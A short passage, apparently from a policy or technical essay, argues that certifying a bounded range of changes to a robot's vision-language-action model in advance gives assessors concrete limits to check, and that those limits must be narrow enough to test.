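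Certifying a range of changes in advance is a technical counterpart to the laws' exemptions for planned changes, and it makes more sense than requiring a full reassessment every time a robot slows down. It also gives an assessor specific limits to examine instead of a promise of future improvements. The limits must still be narrow enough for developers to prove or test that the robot is safe within them. Without a certified range of weights for a vision-language-action model (VLA), its developers have to test and release fixed versions one at a time, or adapt only a smaller part that they can check.
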